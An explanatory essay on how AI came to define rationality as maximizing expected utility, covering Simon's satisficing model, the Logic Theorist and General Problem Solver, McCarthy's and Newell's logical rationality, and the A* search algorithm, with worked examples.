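# From heuristic problem-solving programs to rational agents: how AI textbooks came to define intelligence as maximizing expected utility

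## What is the difference between satisficing and maximizing expected utility?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks in which people use intelligence, such as proving theorems, playing chess or diagnosing disease. AI researchers have worked with different ideas of what it means to choose well. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote programs that searched for solutions using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that don't guarantee success or the best result. Those programs stopped at the first solution that passed a test. Some forty years later, a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined AI as building rational agents. An agent is anything that receives input from an environment and acts on that environment, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. Writers on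 the risks of advanced AI have often reasoned about machines that maximize in this way, and it is not obvious where they found the model.

Simon used the word "satisficing" for setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it, without comparing it with all the others. Maximizing expected utility means taking the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Economists argued over both theories of choice before many programmers took an interest in them.

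### Simon's model of choice

Simon trained as a political scientist and studied how organizations make decisions. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced his doubts about economic theory to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The two agencies that jointly ran the playgrounds argued over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, the managers should have divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. They had no way to do this, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar would produce, and one manager saw a playground as a green space while the other saw it as a place where children play under adult guidance.

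Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) formalized these doubts. He had written the first draft, under the same title (Simon, 1953), as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US Air Force. The model starts from the same elements as standard theory: a set of alternatives, the outcomes each might lead to, a pay-off for every outcome and, where the chooser has them, probabilities. A maximizer computes the expected pay-off of every alternative and picks the alternative with the largest. This requires putting a value on every outcome, ranking all the outcomes consistently and assigning a probability to each. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

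Simon's main simplification was to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The aspiration level is the preset boundary between the two. The chooser first identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Since people tend to examine alternatives one at a time, he added a stopping rule, under which the chooser takes the first satisfactory alternative. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.

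The saving in effort can be very large. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. One person's rough trial on two positions can only indicate the scale of the saving.

One objection to the two-valued pay-off is that someone who is selling a house and would settle for $15,000 surely still prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that a two-valued pay-off can be a fair approximation when extra money above some point matters little to the seller.

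There may also be no option that meets a fixed standard. Simon's answer was that the standard, or aspiration level, changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find, and when they are hard to find it falls until some option qualifies. A chooser who fails to find one can also keep the same standard and search more widely, and Simon described organisms that rely more on wider search as more persistent. He took the idea of aspiration levels from the experimental psychology of Kurt Lewin and others.

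Satisficing also works when goals have no common measure. A person comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige. A maximizer needs an exchange rate among these, such as how much salary a better climate is worth. A satisficer can set a minimum for each and take a job that meets every minimum.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a numerical score for outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. Older writers meant pleasure or happiness by the word "utility", but most decision theorists now mean only that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. The expected utility of an action A is then

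EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The right choice therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order.

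Choices between gambles can show how much more a person values one outcome than another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between the two when the probability of Cardiff is 0.75, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

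This assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is what needs to be shown. In their work on the theory of games, first published in 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, then some utility function exists such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the axioms in a common modern form. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and if she likes P at least as much as Q and Q at least as much as R, she likes P at least as much as R (transitivity). If Q lies between P and R in her ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to her as Q (continuity). And if she likes P at least as much as Q, mixing both with the same third gamble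 in the same proportion doesn't change that (independence). The resulting utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences and leaves open how she arrives at them, so she may never multiply a probability by a utility. Against those who read more into the result, several philosophers have argued that a theorist can represent an agent as a maximizer even if she has nothing like a utility function in her head.

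The theorem's force as a guide to conduct depends on its axioms. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. If a person will trade A for B and B for C, and will then pay to trade C for A, she ends up where she began, minus the payment, and a dealer could repeat the round. Completeness is harder to defend, since a person may have no view on how two very different goods compare, as is the case for Simon's job-seeker. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility, still describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists incommensurable goods and aversion to risk among the challenges to it.

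### One house, two sellers

To see the difference, suppose a seller receives one offer a week for a house. Each offer is equally likely to be $100,000, $110,000 or $120,000, and a refused buyer does not return. Every week on the market, including the first, costs the seller a fixed sum. The seller's utility is the sale price minus these weekly costs.

Suppose a seller gets one offer a week, which is equally likely to be 120, 110 or something lower. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 110 accepts two offers in three, so the sale takes a week and a half on average and brings in an average of 115. If each week costs 4, the satisficer nets 115 − 6 = 109 on average. A seller who holds out for 120 waits three weeks on average and nets 120 − 12 = 108. At a weekly cost of 2, holding out is better, since it nets 114 and the satisficer nets 112.

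| Policy | Average net, week costs 4 | Average net, week costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take any offer | 106 | 108 |
| Take the first offer of at least 110 | 109 | 112 |
| Hold out for 120 | 108 | 114 |
| Hold out for 120 for two weeks, then take 110 or more | 108.4 | 113.1 |

The maximizer works out this table, or something equivalent, and picks the best policy for the weekly cost. The best standard is 110 when a week costs 4 and 120 when it costs 2, with the switch at about 3.33. The satisficer with a fixed standard of 110 uses no probabilities and does no arithmetic, but of these two cases, it gets the best result only when a week costs 4.

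Both sellers, though, accept the first offer that reaches their threshold, so a neighbor who saw one of them take 110 could not tell which kind of seller it was. They differ in where the threshold comes from. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon derived the maximizer's threshold for a seller like this. The lowest acceptable price today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing optimally from then on. With a weekly cost of 4, waiting is worth 109, so 110 is acceptable and 100 is not. With a weekly cost of 2, waiting is worth 114, so the seller should refuse 110.

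Simon then pointed out that this calculation requires the seller to have virtually complete information about the probabilities of offers in all the relevant later periods. Errors in these probabilities can be expensive. Suppose a week costs 2 and the seller believes that the three offers are equally likely, but in fact 100 comes half the time, 110 comes 40% of the time and 120 only 10%. The would-be maximizer holds out for 120, which takes ten weeks on average, and nets an average of 100. A satisficer who takes the first offer of 110 or more nets an average of 108.

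Simon thought that a seller who didn't know the probabilities would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. The last row of the table is a crude version of this policy. It is never the best of the four, but it comes within one point of the best at either cost, and the seller can follow it without knowing the cost or the odds. In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that choosing with adapting aspiration levels might even be equivalent, in the long run, to choosing optimally with search costs included. He cared more that a person could choose this way with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information.

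### How people choose, how they should, and how to build a machine

Arguments about the two models often mix claims that need different kinds of support, and the claim that people satisfice needs support from psychology. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* reviewed experiments in which subjects predicted the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's, with a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but subjects almost never did this. They looked for patterns and guessed X about as often as it appeared, so they were right only 58% of the time. Simon concluded that people could maximize expected utility when gambles were very simple and transparent, but that many stopped doing so when the gambles became even slightly more complicated or less transparent.

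Results like these are evidence against maximizing as a description of people, but weaker evidence for satisficing, because matching the frequency of a symbol is not the same as stopping at a good enough option. To support satisficing, Simon relied on studies of chess players, who search a small part of the possible moves and stop when they find one that is good enough, and on a few field studies, including one of graduating management students looking for jobs. He admitted he could not name many recent field studies.

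The experiments do not settle whether people *should* maximize, just as people's mistakes in addition are no reason to revise arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to draw a further distinction, between the standard for judging an answer and the advice that helps someone reach it. The axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are correct, but no teacher would prescribe them to a child who adds badly. Similarly, expected utility could be the right standard for judging the house seller's policy, and "take the first offer of at least 110" could still be the right advice for a seller who doesn't know the odds. Simon accepted that calling one decision procedure more rational than another usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. He objected to recommending a best solution that no one can compute. For the traveling-salesman problem, which asks for the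 shortest route through many cities, he held that a useful theory of rationality is a theory of efficient procedures for finding good routes.

The designer of a machine must also decide how it will choose, whereas people already have habits of choice. An engineer can build a maximizer even if no human is one, or build a satisficer while believing that expected utility is the correct standard. Simon recognized this early, suggesting in 1955 that his definitions of rational choice might guide the design and use of computers on problems that seemed far beyond any existing or prospective equipment.

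Simon later described two ways of making a decision problem small enough to compute. The first is to simplify the model of the world until the best choice can be calculated. Simon and three colleagues did this for factories that had to plan production under uncertain demand. They assumed that all costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best rule easy to calculate. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory but, at best, satisfactory for the real one, so a program can maximize in its calculations while its builders are satisficing. The second way is to keep more of the real world in the model and accept a satisfactory choice. Simon thought that neither way was better in general.

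By the early 1990s some AI researchers wanted expected utility to play a much larger role in the field. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) argued that the economic theory of rationality should matter as much to AI as logic did. He also distinguished explicitly rational choices, which an agent makes by calculating and comparing the alternatives, from implicitly rational ones, which are the most preferred however the agent arrived at them. A traveler who copies a better-informed companion may choose rationally with hardly any thought. According to Doyle, designers normally want the implicit kind because they expect it to need less computation. In this sense, an engineer judges whether a machine is rational by its behavior, and its program may contain no utilities or probabilities. Bounded optimality, a later idea in the same line of thought, sets the goal of finding the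 best program that a given machine can run.

The main dates run as follows.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern publish their theory of games. The second edition, of 1947, adds the axiomatic proof about utility. |
| 1947 | Simon publishes *Administrative Behavior*, his first book on decisions in organizations. |
| 1953 | Simon drafts his model of limited choice for RAND. |
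| 1954 | The statistician Leonard Savage derives an agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. |
| 1955 | Simon publishes the finished model. |
| 1956 | Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proves theorems by heuristic search. |
| 1957 | Simon introduces the term "bounded rationality" for the rationality possible to a chooser with limited information, time and computing power. |
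| 1978 | Simon receives the Nobel prize in economics. |
| 1988 | Judea Pearl's book on Bayesian networks gives AI researchers a practical way to compute with probabilities. |
| 1992 | Doyle calls for economic rationality to stand beside logic in AI. |
| 1995 | Russell and Norvig publish their textbook of AI as the design of rational agents. |

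## How did the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver work, and did they satisfice?

The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver (GPS) worked by heuristic search, generating candidate steps and using rules of thumb to choose which to pursue. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems in logic, and GPS to solve many sorts of problem with one set of methods. Both programs stopped at the first solution they found. A satisficer would do the same, but so would a maximizer in some cases.

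### The Logic Theorist

According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Laird and Rosenbloom's review of Newell's research, the three men started with geometry and then switched to logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Simon worked through the program by hand in December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956.

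The theorems are about sentences built with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or a consequence of statements above it. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but not which legal step to take.

The Logic Theorist works backward from the theorem it has to prove. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described four methods, which the program tries in this order:

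| Method | To prove | The program looks for | It must then prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | B | a theorem that turns into B when other expressions replace its variables | nothing more |
| Detachment | B | a theorem "A implies B" | A |
| Forward chaining | "a implies c" | a theorem "a implies b" | "b implies c" |
| Backward chaining | "a implies c" | a theorem "b implies c" | "a implies b" |

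Suppose the program has to prove "p implies p", and its memory holds the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough to the target. Detachment finds a theorem that amounts to "p implies (p implies p)", which would give the target if the program could prove p. It can't, because p can be any sentence, true or false. Forward chaining works because the program already has "p implies (p or p)" and needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is the axiom.

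Detachment and chaining often leave a new expression to prove. The program adds it to a list of subproblems and applies the same four methods to it, which can produce further subproblems. It records which subproblems it has tried and doesn't repeat them.

Two heuristics keep this network of subproblems small. One is a similarity test, which compares expressions by how deeply they nest, how many different variables they have and how many places those variables fill. By this measure, "p implies (p or p)" and "q implies (q implies q)" are similar. The program tries substitution only in theorems similar to the target, about 10% of those in memory.

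The other heuristic is to use the target to choose the substitution. To get "r implies (r or r)" from "p implies (q or p)", the program compares the first variable in each and finds that r must replace p, so it never has to try anything else for p.

### What the Logic Theorist proved

Newell and colleagues ran the Logic Theorist on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations a second. They gave it the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia*, in the book's order. The program stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52 (73%). About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the rest took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

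The Logic Theorist's success depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. With the earlier theorems stored, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds, but with only the axioms it failed. When the researchers added just theorem 2.03 to the axioms, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Its score of 38 was therefore partly due to Whitehead and Russell, who had arranged the chapter so that later theorems could build on earlier ones.

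Extra theorems could also slow the program down. It took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, but about 15 minutes with only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

A program could instead generate every possible proof in turn until one ended in the right theorem, but the number of candidates multiplies with each step. If every step offered ten choices, there would be 10¹⁵ sequences of fifteen steps, and a machine that checked 15,000 a second would need about 2,100 years to check them all.

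Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive method would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. They had devised the exhaustive method themselves, so the estimate doesn't show that every systematic method would be as slow. In exchange for its speed, the Logic Theorist sometimes stopped without proving a theorem that an exhaustive search would eventually have proved.

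### The program as a theory of thinking

Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), the RAND report that specified the Logic Theorist, described the program's heuristics as similar to the ones people use. In 1958 Newell and colleagues went further and offered the program as a theory of human problem solving, comparing it to the differential equations that describe an electrical circuit. The equations predict what a circuit will do without looking like one, and a program can predict a person's behavior in the same way without resembling a brain.

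Their evidence was a list of similarities between the program and people. Like the program, people solve a hard problem more easily after solving simpler ones that lead up to it, and a hint can help them solve a problem that had defeated them. People also get stuck in one approach, which psychologists call "set". The Logic Theorist does something similar when it searches its whole list for theorems to use in substitution and passes over others that would suit detachment.

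One objection is that two systems can produce the same results by different processes. Newell and his colleagues replied that nobody else had specified processes that could produce those results, apart from exhaustive search. This was a fair criticism of rival theories, which were vague, but it shows only that a mind *could* work like the Logic Theorist. The three men had written the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to data about people, and they said that a more exact test would have to wait for new experiments.

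### The General Problem Solver

In those experiments, college students solved logic problems while thinking aloud. Laird and Rosenbloom report that the transcripts showed a more goal-directed strategy than the Logic Theorist's. The students tended to pick a rule because it would bring the current expression closer to the one they wanted. Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on GPS in 1957 to reproduce this behavior. They also wanted to separate problem-solving methods from the facts about any one subject, so that one program could work on many subjects.

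They presented GPS at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. A problem for GPS consists of objects and operators that turn one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules of inference.

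GPS chooses operators by means-ends analysis. It finds a difference between the current situation and the goal, then looks for an operator that reduces that difference. The paper's everyday example is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

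GPS does this with three types of goal:

- To *transform* object a into object b, it compares the two and picks out the most important difference. It sets itself the goal of reducing that difference, and then the goal of transforming the result into b.
- To *reduce* a difference, it looks up an operator that affects differences of that type and sets itself the goal of applying it.
- To *apply* an operator to an object, it checks whether the object has the form that the operator requires. If not, it sets itself the goal of transforming the object into that form.

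Each type of goal can therefore lead to the others, and the process repeats at deeper levels until the objects match or GPS runs out of things to try.

For logic problems, the programmers gave GPS a table with a row for each of six types of difference and a column for each of twelve operators. A mark shows that the operator affects that difference. The programmers also ranked the differences by difficulty, with a missing variable as the most difficult and a wrong position as the least. Any difference between two whole expressions ranks above a difference between their parts. GPS works on the most difficult differences first, even if this creates new, easier ones.

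### A proof in sixteen goals

In one of the paper's examples, GPS starts with "R and (not-P implies Q)" and has to derive "(Q or P) and R". The example involves three of the twelve operators. The swap rule changes "A or B" into "B or A", and "A and B" into "B and A". The implication rule changes "A implies B" into "not-A or B". A third rule changes "A or B" into "not (not-A and not-B)".

| Goals | What GPS does | Expression afterwards |
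|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Compares the start with the target, finds R on the wrong side, looks up the swap rule and applies it | (not-P implies Q) and R |
| 5–6 | Compares again, finds "implies" on the left where the target has "or", and sets the goal of reducing this difference | no change |
| 7–9 | Tries the third rule, which needs an "or" to work on. This brings back the difference in goal 6, so GPS rejects the new goal as no easier than the old one | no change |
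| 10–11 | Tries the implication rule, with not-P as A and Q as B. The two "nots" in front of P cancel | (P or Q) and R |
| 12–15 | Finds P and Q in the wrong order and applies the swap rule to the left part | (Q or P) and R |
| 16 | Compares again, finds no difference and stops | (Q or P) and R |

The rejection at goal 9 keeps GPS from going in a circle. Newell, Shaw and Simon warned that they had concentrated on the correct path for lack of space, and that their examples did not properly convey the amount of trial and error in the search.

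The same methods worked in trigonometry once the programmers had defined new objects, operators and differences. The paper traces a proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, which took 33 goals. By 1959 GPS could also simplify algebraic expressions and, with a table of integrals, integrate fairly simple functions. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, it later solved a variety of other problems, which Ernst and Newell described in a 1969 book.

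### Where GPS failed

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to make up for this with a planning method, which drops some of a problem's detail, solves the simpler version and uses that solution as a guide to the original. In logic, GPS ignored the connectives and the order of the symbols, so "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" became "(PR)(QR)".

Planning can save a lot of work. If each step has ten options, a six-step problem has a million possible sequences, while three two-step problems have 300 in total. But a plan can turn out to be impossible to carry out once the details are restored. In the paper's example, the first plan failed for this reason and the second succeeded.

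Other weaknesses were harder to repair. Once GPS started on a subgoal, it could go ever deeper into an unpromising line because the routine working on the subgoal ignored the wider problem. A programmer also had to decide beforehand which operators and features to include. In a travel problem, for example, someone has to realize that tickets and money matter. Laird and Rosenbloom consider this a serious gap because knowing what to include is a key part of solving any problem.

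Some puzzles didn't suit means-ends analysis. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit. A person who knows that D is 5 can conclude that T is 0, because 5 + 5 ends in 0. That conclusion comes from knowledge about the current state of the puzzle, and comparing that state with the finished sum helps little. Newell and Simon came to write such knowledge as separate if-then rules, each applying whenever its conditions hold.

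According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell focused more and more on the limitations and inflexibility that kept these early programs from developing into a general theory of the mind.

### GPS and people thinking aloud

To compare people with GPS, Newell and Simon themselves did the slow work of turning each transcript into a graph of the person's decisions. The graphs showed that people searched among the legal operators and often chose one because it reduced a difference, much as GPS did. But people also paused for short bursts of rough planning before returning to the details. Even the version of GPS that could plan never switched between planning and details as flexibly as people did.

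The similarities are weaker evidence for GPS than they may seem, because Newell and Simon said in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that many of the program's basic mechanisms had come from careful analysis of such transcripts. A model should fit the data its designers built it from. Predicting what new people do on new problems is a harder test.

### A generator and a test

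In their Turing lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon drew a general claim from twenty years of experience with programs like these. Their heuristic search hypothesis concerns "physical symbol systems", by which they meant machines or brains that store symbols and have processes for changing them. According to the hypothesis, such a system solves a problem by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until it produces a solution. They presented this as an empirical generalization that they could not yet derive from anything more basic.

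On this account, stating a problem requires a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. Chess has a simple test for a win, checkmate, but Newell and Simon knew of no generator that produced only winning moves. Players and programs therefore have to generate ordinary moves and estimate how good they are.

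A good generator can make most of the search unnecessary. A poor generator would solve AX + B = CX + D by trying numbers until one worked, while a better one subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Each step removes a difference between the equation and the form "X = a number", so this is means-ends analysis without backtracking.

When a generator has less information to guide it, the search branches like a tree. If each expression leads to B new ones, a search to depth D has Bᴰ branches. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs sometimes searched a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They concluded that a system shows intelligence by using information about the problem to find solutions early, and that the amount of searching doesn't measure intelligence. If solutions were scattered at random, no system could do better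 than any other except by luck.

The hypothesis is so broad that it would be hard to refute. Newell and Simon admitted that the equation is an unusual example of search, since it never branches. If solving it counts as search, almost any step-by-step procedure does. Their reason for expecting heuristic search is more specific. Real machines and brains have too little computing power for the problems they face, so they can examine only a few possibilities and must keep choosing what to do next.

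### Did the programs satisfice?

The two programs treat proofs much as the chooser in Simon's 1955 model treats options. A sequence of steps either reaches the target or doesn't, and the program stops at the first one that does. The Logic Theorist printed the first proof it found and did not look for a shorter one.

Neither program represents probabilities or utilities. GPS comes closest when it evaluates a new goal before working on it. Newell, Shaw and Simon described this step as checking whether the goal is worth achieving and whether success seems likely, which sounds like utility and probability. In the sixteen-goal proof, however, GPS makes this check by ranking differences in order of difficulty, without numbers it could multiply or average.

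A program that stops at the first proof isn't necessarily a satisficer. If any proof is as good as another, a maximizer would stop at the first one too. Satisficers and maximizers behave differently when some solutions are better than others, or when searching uses time or other resources. A maximizer that preferred short proofs would have to weigh the chance of finding a shorter one against the time it would take. The Logic Theorist and GPS could not do this, and methods that guarantee the best solution belong to a different line of work on search.

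The programs also lack the adjustable aspiration level of Simon's model. If the Logic Theorist doesn't find a proof, it eventually stops searching without accepting anything less.

Programs of this type often choose their next step by comparing the options and taking the one that looks best. GPS works on the most important difference first. Other programs used "best-first" search, which continues from whichever expression seems closest to the goal, and Newell and Simon saw the beginnings of this method in the Logic Theorist. On balance, "satisficing" is a fair description of how the two programs accept a solution but a poor description of how they search, because a program can take the most promising step at each point and still accept the first complete solution it finds.

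Newell, Shaw and Simon did not use the word "satisfice" in their 1958 paper on the theory of problem solving or their 1959 paper on GPS, and neither paper cites Simon's 1955 article. In the Turing lecture's account of heuristic search, Newell and Simon mention aspiration levels once, remarking that one can guarantee success by setting them low. The remark was about how to judge the achievements of AI research, not how a program decides when to stop.

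The closest link in the lecture between the programs and satisficing is the argument from limited computing power, which is also why Simon thought that people satisfice. But when he later cited chess players as evidence for satisficing, he was making a claim about people. Describing the Logic Theorist and GPS as satisficers applies his theory of choice to them after the fact.

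## What did AI textbooks count as rational before 1990?

Most AI textbooks before 1990 did not define rationality, but many researchers used a standard from logic, called logical rationality, under which an agent takes an action it believes will achieve one of its goals. This standard considers only whether the agent believes something and whether an outcome meets the goal, not degrees of belief or preference. McCarthy (1958) designed a program around it in *Programs with Common Sense*, and Newell (1980) stated it as a general principle in *The Knowledge Level*. Between those dates, other researchers found a form of heuristic search that guarantees an optimal solution. AI therefore had at least two other standards for choosing well before expected utility became prominent in the 1990s.

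### McCarthy's advice taker

John McCarthy called his proposed program the advice taker. The heuristics of the Logic Theorist were part of its code, so changing how it searched meant rewriting that code. McCarthy wanted to write heuristics as sentences in a formal language, alongside the facts, so that a person could improve the program by telling it things. The program would draw conclusions from a list of sentences and carry out any conclusion that was an order.

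In McCarthy's example, he is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The premises include this goal, the locations of McCarthy, his car and the airport, and the rules that he can walk anywhere in his home and drive anywhere in the county. The program deduces that he can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving. The last of the sixteen premises is that if he wants a result, and doing one thing and then another can bring it about, he should do the first thing. The program therefore concludes that he should walk to the car.

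"Want" has no degrees in this rule. If McCarthy had added a bus to the premises, the same rule would also have produced the conclusion that he should walk to the bus stop, and the program could not have determined which plan was faster or less likely to fail.

McCarthy thought that a machine with human-level intelligence would need a concept of partial success, because clear successes and failures are too rare on difficult problems. But he concentrated on making it easy to express useful changes in a program's behavior, and he had not yet begun to program the advice taker.

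### Newell's knowledge level

Newell gave *The Knowledge Level* as the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in August 1980, and the association's magazine printed it in 1981. He began with the levels at which engineers describe a computer, such as electrical circuits, logic gates and programs. Each level has its own laws, and a programmer seldom has to think about voltages. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level, at which an observer describes the machine as an agent with goals, knowledge and possible actions, and ignores how the program stores or processes the knowledge. People predict one another this way when they expect a friend to fix a car because he knows about cars.

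The law of behavior at this level is Newell's principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell contrasted this with principles in physics, such as the one that light takes the quickest path, because his own had no "notion of optimal or best". He then extended it to cover more cases:

- If several actions lead to the same goal, the agent selects all of them, which means that it keeps them all as candidates.
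- If the agent has several goals, it keeps only the actions that serve all of them. A general goal of saving effort can therefore decide between two ways of reaching the airport.

These rules don't help when no action serves every goal, or when an action may fail. Newell acknowledged that one could add preferences among goals and calculations of expected value, and he cited von Neumann and Morgenstern. But he denied that any such additions would produce a principle that always determines what an agent does.

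His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. A tiger is behind one, and the princess's beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry, is behind the other. An observer could know everything the princess knows and still not know which door she chose.

In a footnote, Newell objected more directly that utility theory determines an agent's choices only by assuming a complete set of preferences, which already specify every choice, instead of deriving the choices from goals and knowledge. This is only partly fair. A few comparisons can fix the traveler's utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, and those utilities then predict her choices among gambles she has never considered. Her knowledge also matters, since it determines the probabilities. But the method does need complete preferences, and the princess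 may have had no settled preference between her lover's death and his marriage to someone else.

Newell's principle resembles satisficing because an action either reaches the goal or doesn't. But Simon started from the limits on what people can compute, and Newell's agent has no such limits. If its knowledge consists of a set of logical sentences, it knows everything that follows from them. Newell admitted that no person knows all the consequences of an arbitrary set of axioms. He answered that the knowledge level is only an approximation, often a poor one, and that the limits appear at the level of programs, where machines have to search. On this view, heuristic search is how a machine with limited computing power approximates a logically rational agent.

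In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian traced the logical definition of rationality to McCarthy and Newell. They judged that this definition had provided AI's theoretical foundation, if AI had ever had one. They explained that early researchers paid so little attention to how much computation programs needed because McCarthy believed the field should first work out what a program could do in principle and only later what it could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian thought he was probably right about the early years.

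Russell and Subramanian were arguing for a new foundation, so they had a reason to describe the old one as dominant and inadequate. Doyle, who also thought that logic had swayed much of AI, was arguing for a change too. Still, McCarthy's airport rule and Newell's principle plainly contain the definition. Russell and Subramanian wrote instead in their abstract that AI had relied since its inception on "perfect rationality", which they defined as maximizing expected utility, but their historical section is the better guide to what AI researchers had written.

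### How A* finds the cheapest path

Logical rationality gives an agent no reason to prefer a short route to a long one if both reach the goal, unless taking a short route is itself a goal. Search researchers had a way to find the best route by 1968, when Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published the A* (pronounced "A star") algorithm in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), covers A* alongside Shakey, the institute's mobile robot.

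Hart and his colleagues wanted to combine two approaches. Mathematicians had algorithms that always found the shortest path through a network, but they cared less about how much computing these took. Heuristic programs saved computing but generally couldn't guarantee the shortest path.

A* works on a network of nodes joined by links, each of which has a cost. The nodes might be cities and the costs road distances. For each node n that it reaches, the algorithm computes

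f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum is an estimate for the whole journey through n. For roads, h can be the straight-line distance to the goal. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Put the start on a list of open nodes.
2. Take the open node with the lowest f. If there is a tie, prefer a goal.
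3. If this node is a goal, stop and return the path to it.
4. Otherwise, close the node, compute f for each node it leads to, and add those nodes to the open list. Reopen a closed node if there is now a cheaper path to it. Return to step 2.

Suppose the start S links to A at a cost of 1 and to B at a cost of 4. The link from A to the goal G costs 6, and the link from B to G costs 1. The estimates are h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1, and h(G) is 0 because G is the goal.

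| Node taken | Open nodes afterwards, with f |
|---|---|
| S | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 4 + 1 = 5 |
| A | B: 5; G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| B | G: 5 + 0 = 5 |
| G | A* stops and returns S–B–G, at a cost of 5 |

A program that stopped at the first path it generated would return S–A–G, at a cost of 7. A* generates that path too, but it doesn't stop until G has the lowest f on the list. By then it has found the lower-cost path through B.

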